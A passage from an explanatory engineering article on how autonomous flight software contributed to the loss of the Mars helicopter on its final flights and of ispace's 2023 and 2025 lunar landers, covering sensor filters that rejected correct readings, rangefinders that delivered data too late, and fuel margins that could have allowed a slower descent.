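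On Flight 71, the software recognised the problem and acted on it, but this failed because a safe landing depended on the missing information. On Flight 72, the helicopter was already landing when it could no longer track the ground, and stopping the descent would have given the speed error more time to grow.

A safer choice existed only before takeoff. After Flight 70, the team could perhaps have planned a route over rockier ground. After Flight 71, the helicopter was already surrounded by sand, and staying on the ground would have preserved it but ended its work as a scout. The warnings from these two flights were therefore more useful to the people planning the next flight than to the software flying the helicopter.

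### A correct altitude that software rejected

The Japanese company ispace lost its first lunar lander on 26 April 2023 (Japanese time) because its software rejected readings from a working sensor. The lander estimated its altitude with inertial sensors and a laser rangefinder. Their readings had agreed earlier in the descent, according to SpaceNews.

Then the lander flew over the rim of a crater, a cliff about 3 kilometres high, and the measured altitude rose sharply. The new reading was correct, but it differed so much from the software's estimate that the software classified it as a sensor fault and ignored the rangefinder from then on. ispace's *Landing Anomaly Identified for Future Mission Improvements* (2023) explains that the company had included this filter to protect the lander from faulty altitude readings.

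The lander completed its planned braking and slowed to less than 1 metre per second. Its estimated altitude was zero, but its true altitude was about 5 kilometres. It kept descending slowly until it ran out of fuel, then fell. At 1 metre per second, the remaining descent would have taken 83 minutes. A free fall from that height on the Moon takes about 79 seconds and ends at roughly 127 metres per second.

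This failure resembles the one in the pedestrian example, where a filter rejected a distance sensor that had recovered. A filter that discards one correct reading in a thousand would accept a reading 3 kilometres from its prediction only if it calculated a standard deviation of at least 900 metres for its prediction errors. ispace hasn't published the variance its software calculated, but whatever the value, the software continued to act on an estimated altitude of zero.

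The first link failed because a large disagreement should have raised doubt about both the sensor and the estimate. The slow descent was the planned final phase and not a response to uncertainty, although it looks cautious. It was also dangerous, since a lander burns fuel even to hover.

It would have been better for the software to reconsider the readings it had rejected. The rangefinder presumably continued to indicate several kilometres, and the lander didn't touch down when expected. Both fit the rangefinder's reading and contradict the estimated altitude. The software could then have increased its variance and accepted the sensor again, as the NASA handbook on navigation filters recommends. This might have come too late, but ispace doesn't state how much fuel remained when the estimated altitude reached zero.

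Engineers could also have caught the mistake before launch. ispace changed the landing site after a major design review in February 2021. Its later simulations didn't adequately represent the terrain along the new route, so nothing in them would have caused the filter to reject a good reading.

### Range readings that came too late

On the second attempt, on 6 June 2025, the rangefinders began delivering valid data much too late. ispace (2025) attributed the crash to this hardware problem and ruled out faults in the guidance software and engines. The figures below come from ispace's *Technical Cause Analysis* (2025).

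| Altitude | Plan | Actual flight |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 m | Valid range data by this point | No valid data |
| 893 m | | First valid reading |
| About 650 m | Descending at 44 m/s | Descending at 66 m/s |
| 192 m | | 42 m/s, last data received |
| Surface | Soft landing | Impact at an estimated 14–20 m/s |

The lander would have needed to decelerate at 1.5 m/s² to stop from 44 m/s within 650 metres. From 66 m/s, it needed to decelerate at 3.4 m/s², in addition to the thrust that offsets lunar gravity. It braked hard once the readings arrived, but it was too low to stop in time.

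ispace had expected a range of at least 3 kilometres. In field tests, a stationary rangefinder worked at up to 7.5 kilometres. The manufacturer estimated that high speed might shorten this by 30% at worst, and ispace assumed 60% to be safe, which gave 3 kilometres. However, tests with a moving sensor covered distances of only about 1.5 kilometres. On darker ground than ispace expected at the landing site, the stationary range was only 3 to 4.5 kilometres. Applying the same 60% loss to those figures gives 1.2 to 1.8 kilometres, much closer to what happened. ispace can't rule out that the lunar soil reflected less light than expected, or that radiation had damaged the sensors.

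The lander carried two rangefinders, but both gave the same results, so the spare did not help. ispace's *External Review Task Force Report* (2026) found that the software could handle the failure of one rangefinder but had no fallback if both performed poorly. Engineers had identified this risk and told management. The task force judged management's view of its probability "not appropriate".

Without range data, the lander depended on inertial sensors, whose uncertainty grows large, according to the task force. The missing readings were easy to detect, but the lander did not change its descent in response to them or to the growing uncertainty.

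The lander could probably have descended more safely by slowing down. It had about 4% more propellant than the descent plan allowed for, and the task force recommends using such a surplus for a safer approach. A landing from low lunar orbit has to cancel a speed of about 1,600 metres per second, so 4% of the propellant could change the lander's speed by very roughly 60 metres per second, enough to hover for about 40 seconds. Between altitudes of 2.8 and 0.9 kilometres, the lander descended at around 65 metres per second. At 44 metres per second, this part of the descent would have taken 14 seconds longer, well within what the surplus allowed, and the first valid reading would have come while there was still room to brake. Slowing down might also have produced a reading earlier, since ispace lists high speed among the possible reasons why the rangefinders failed.

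The lander would have had to slow down before it was clear whether the rangefinders would recover. If they hadn't, the extra 40 seconds would only have delayed the crash, unless the lander had another way to measure its altitude. The task force therefore also recommends a camera system that estimates altitude and speed from the terrain without needing an altitude from the other sensors.
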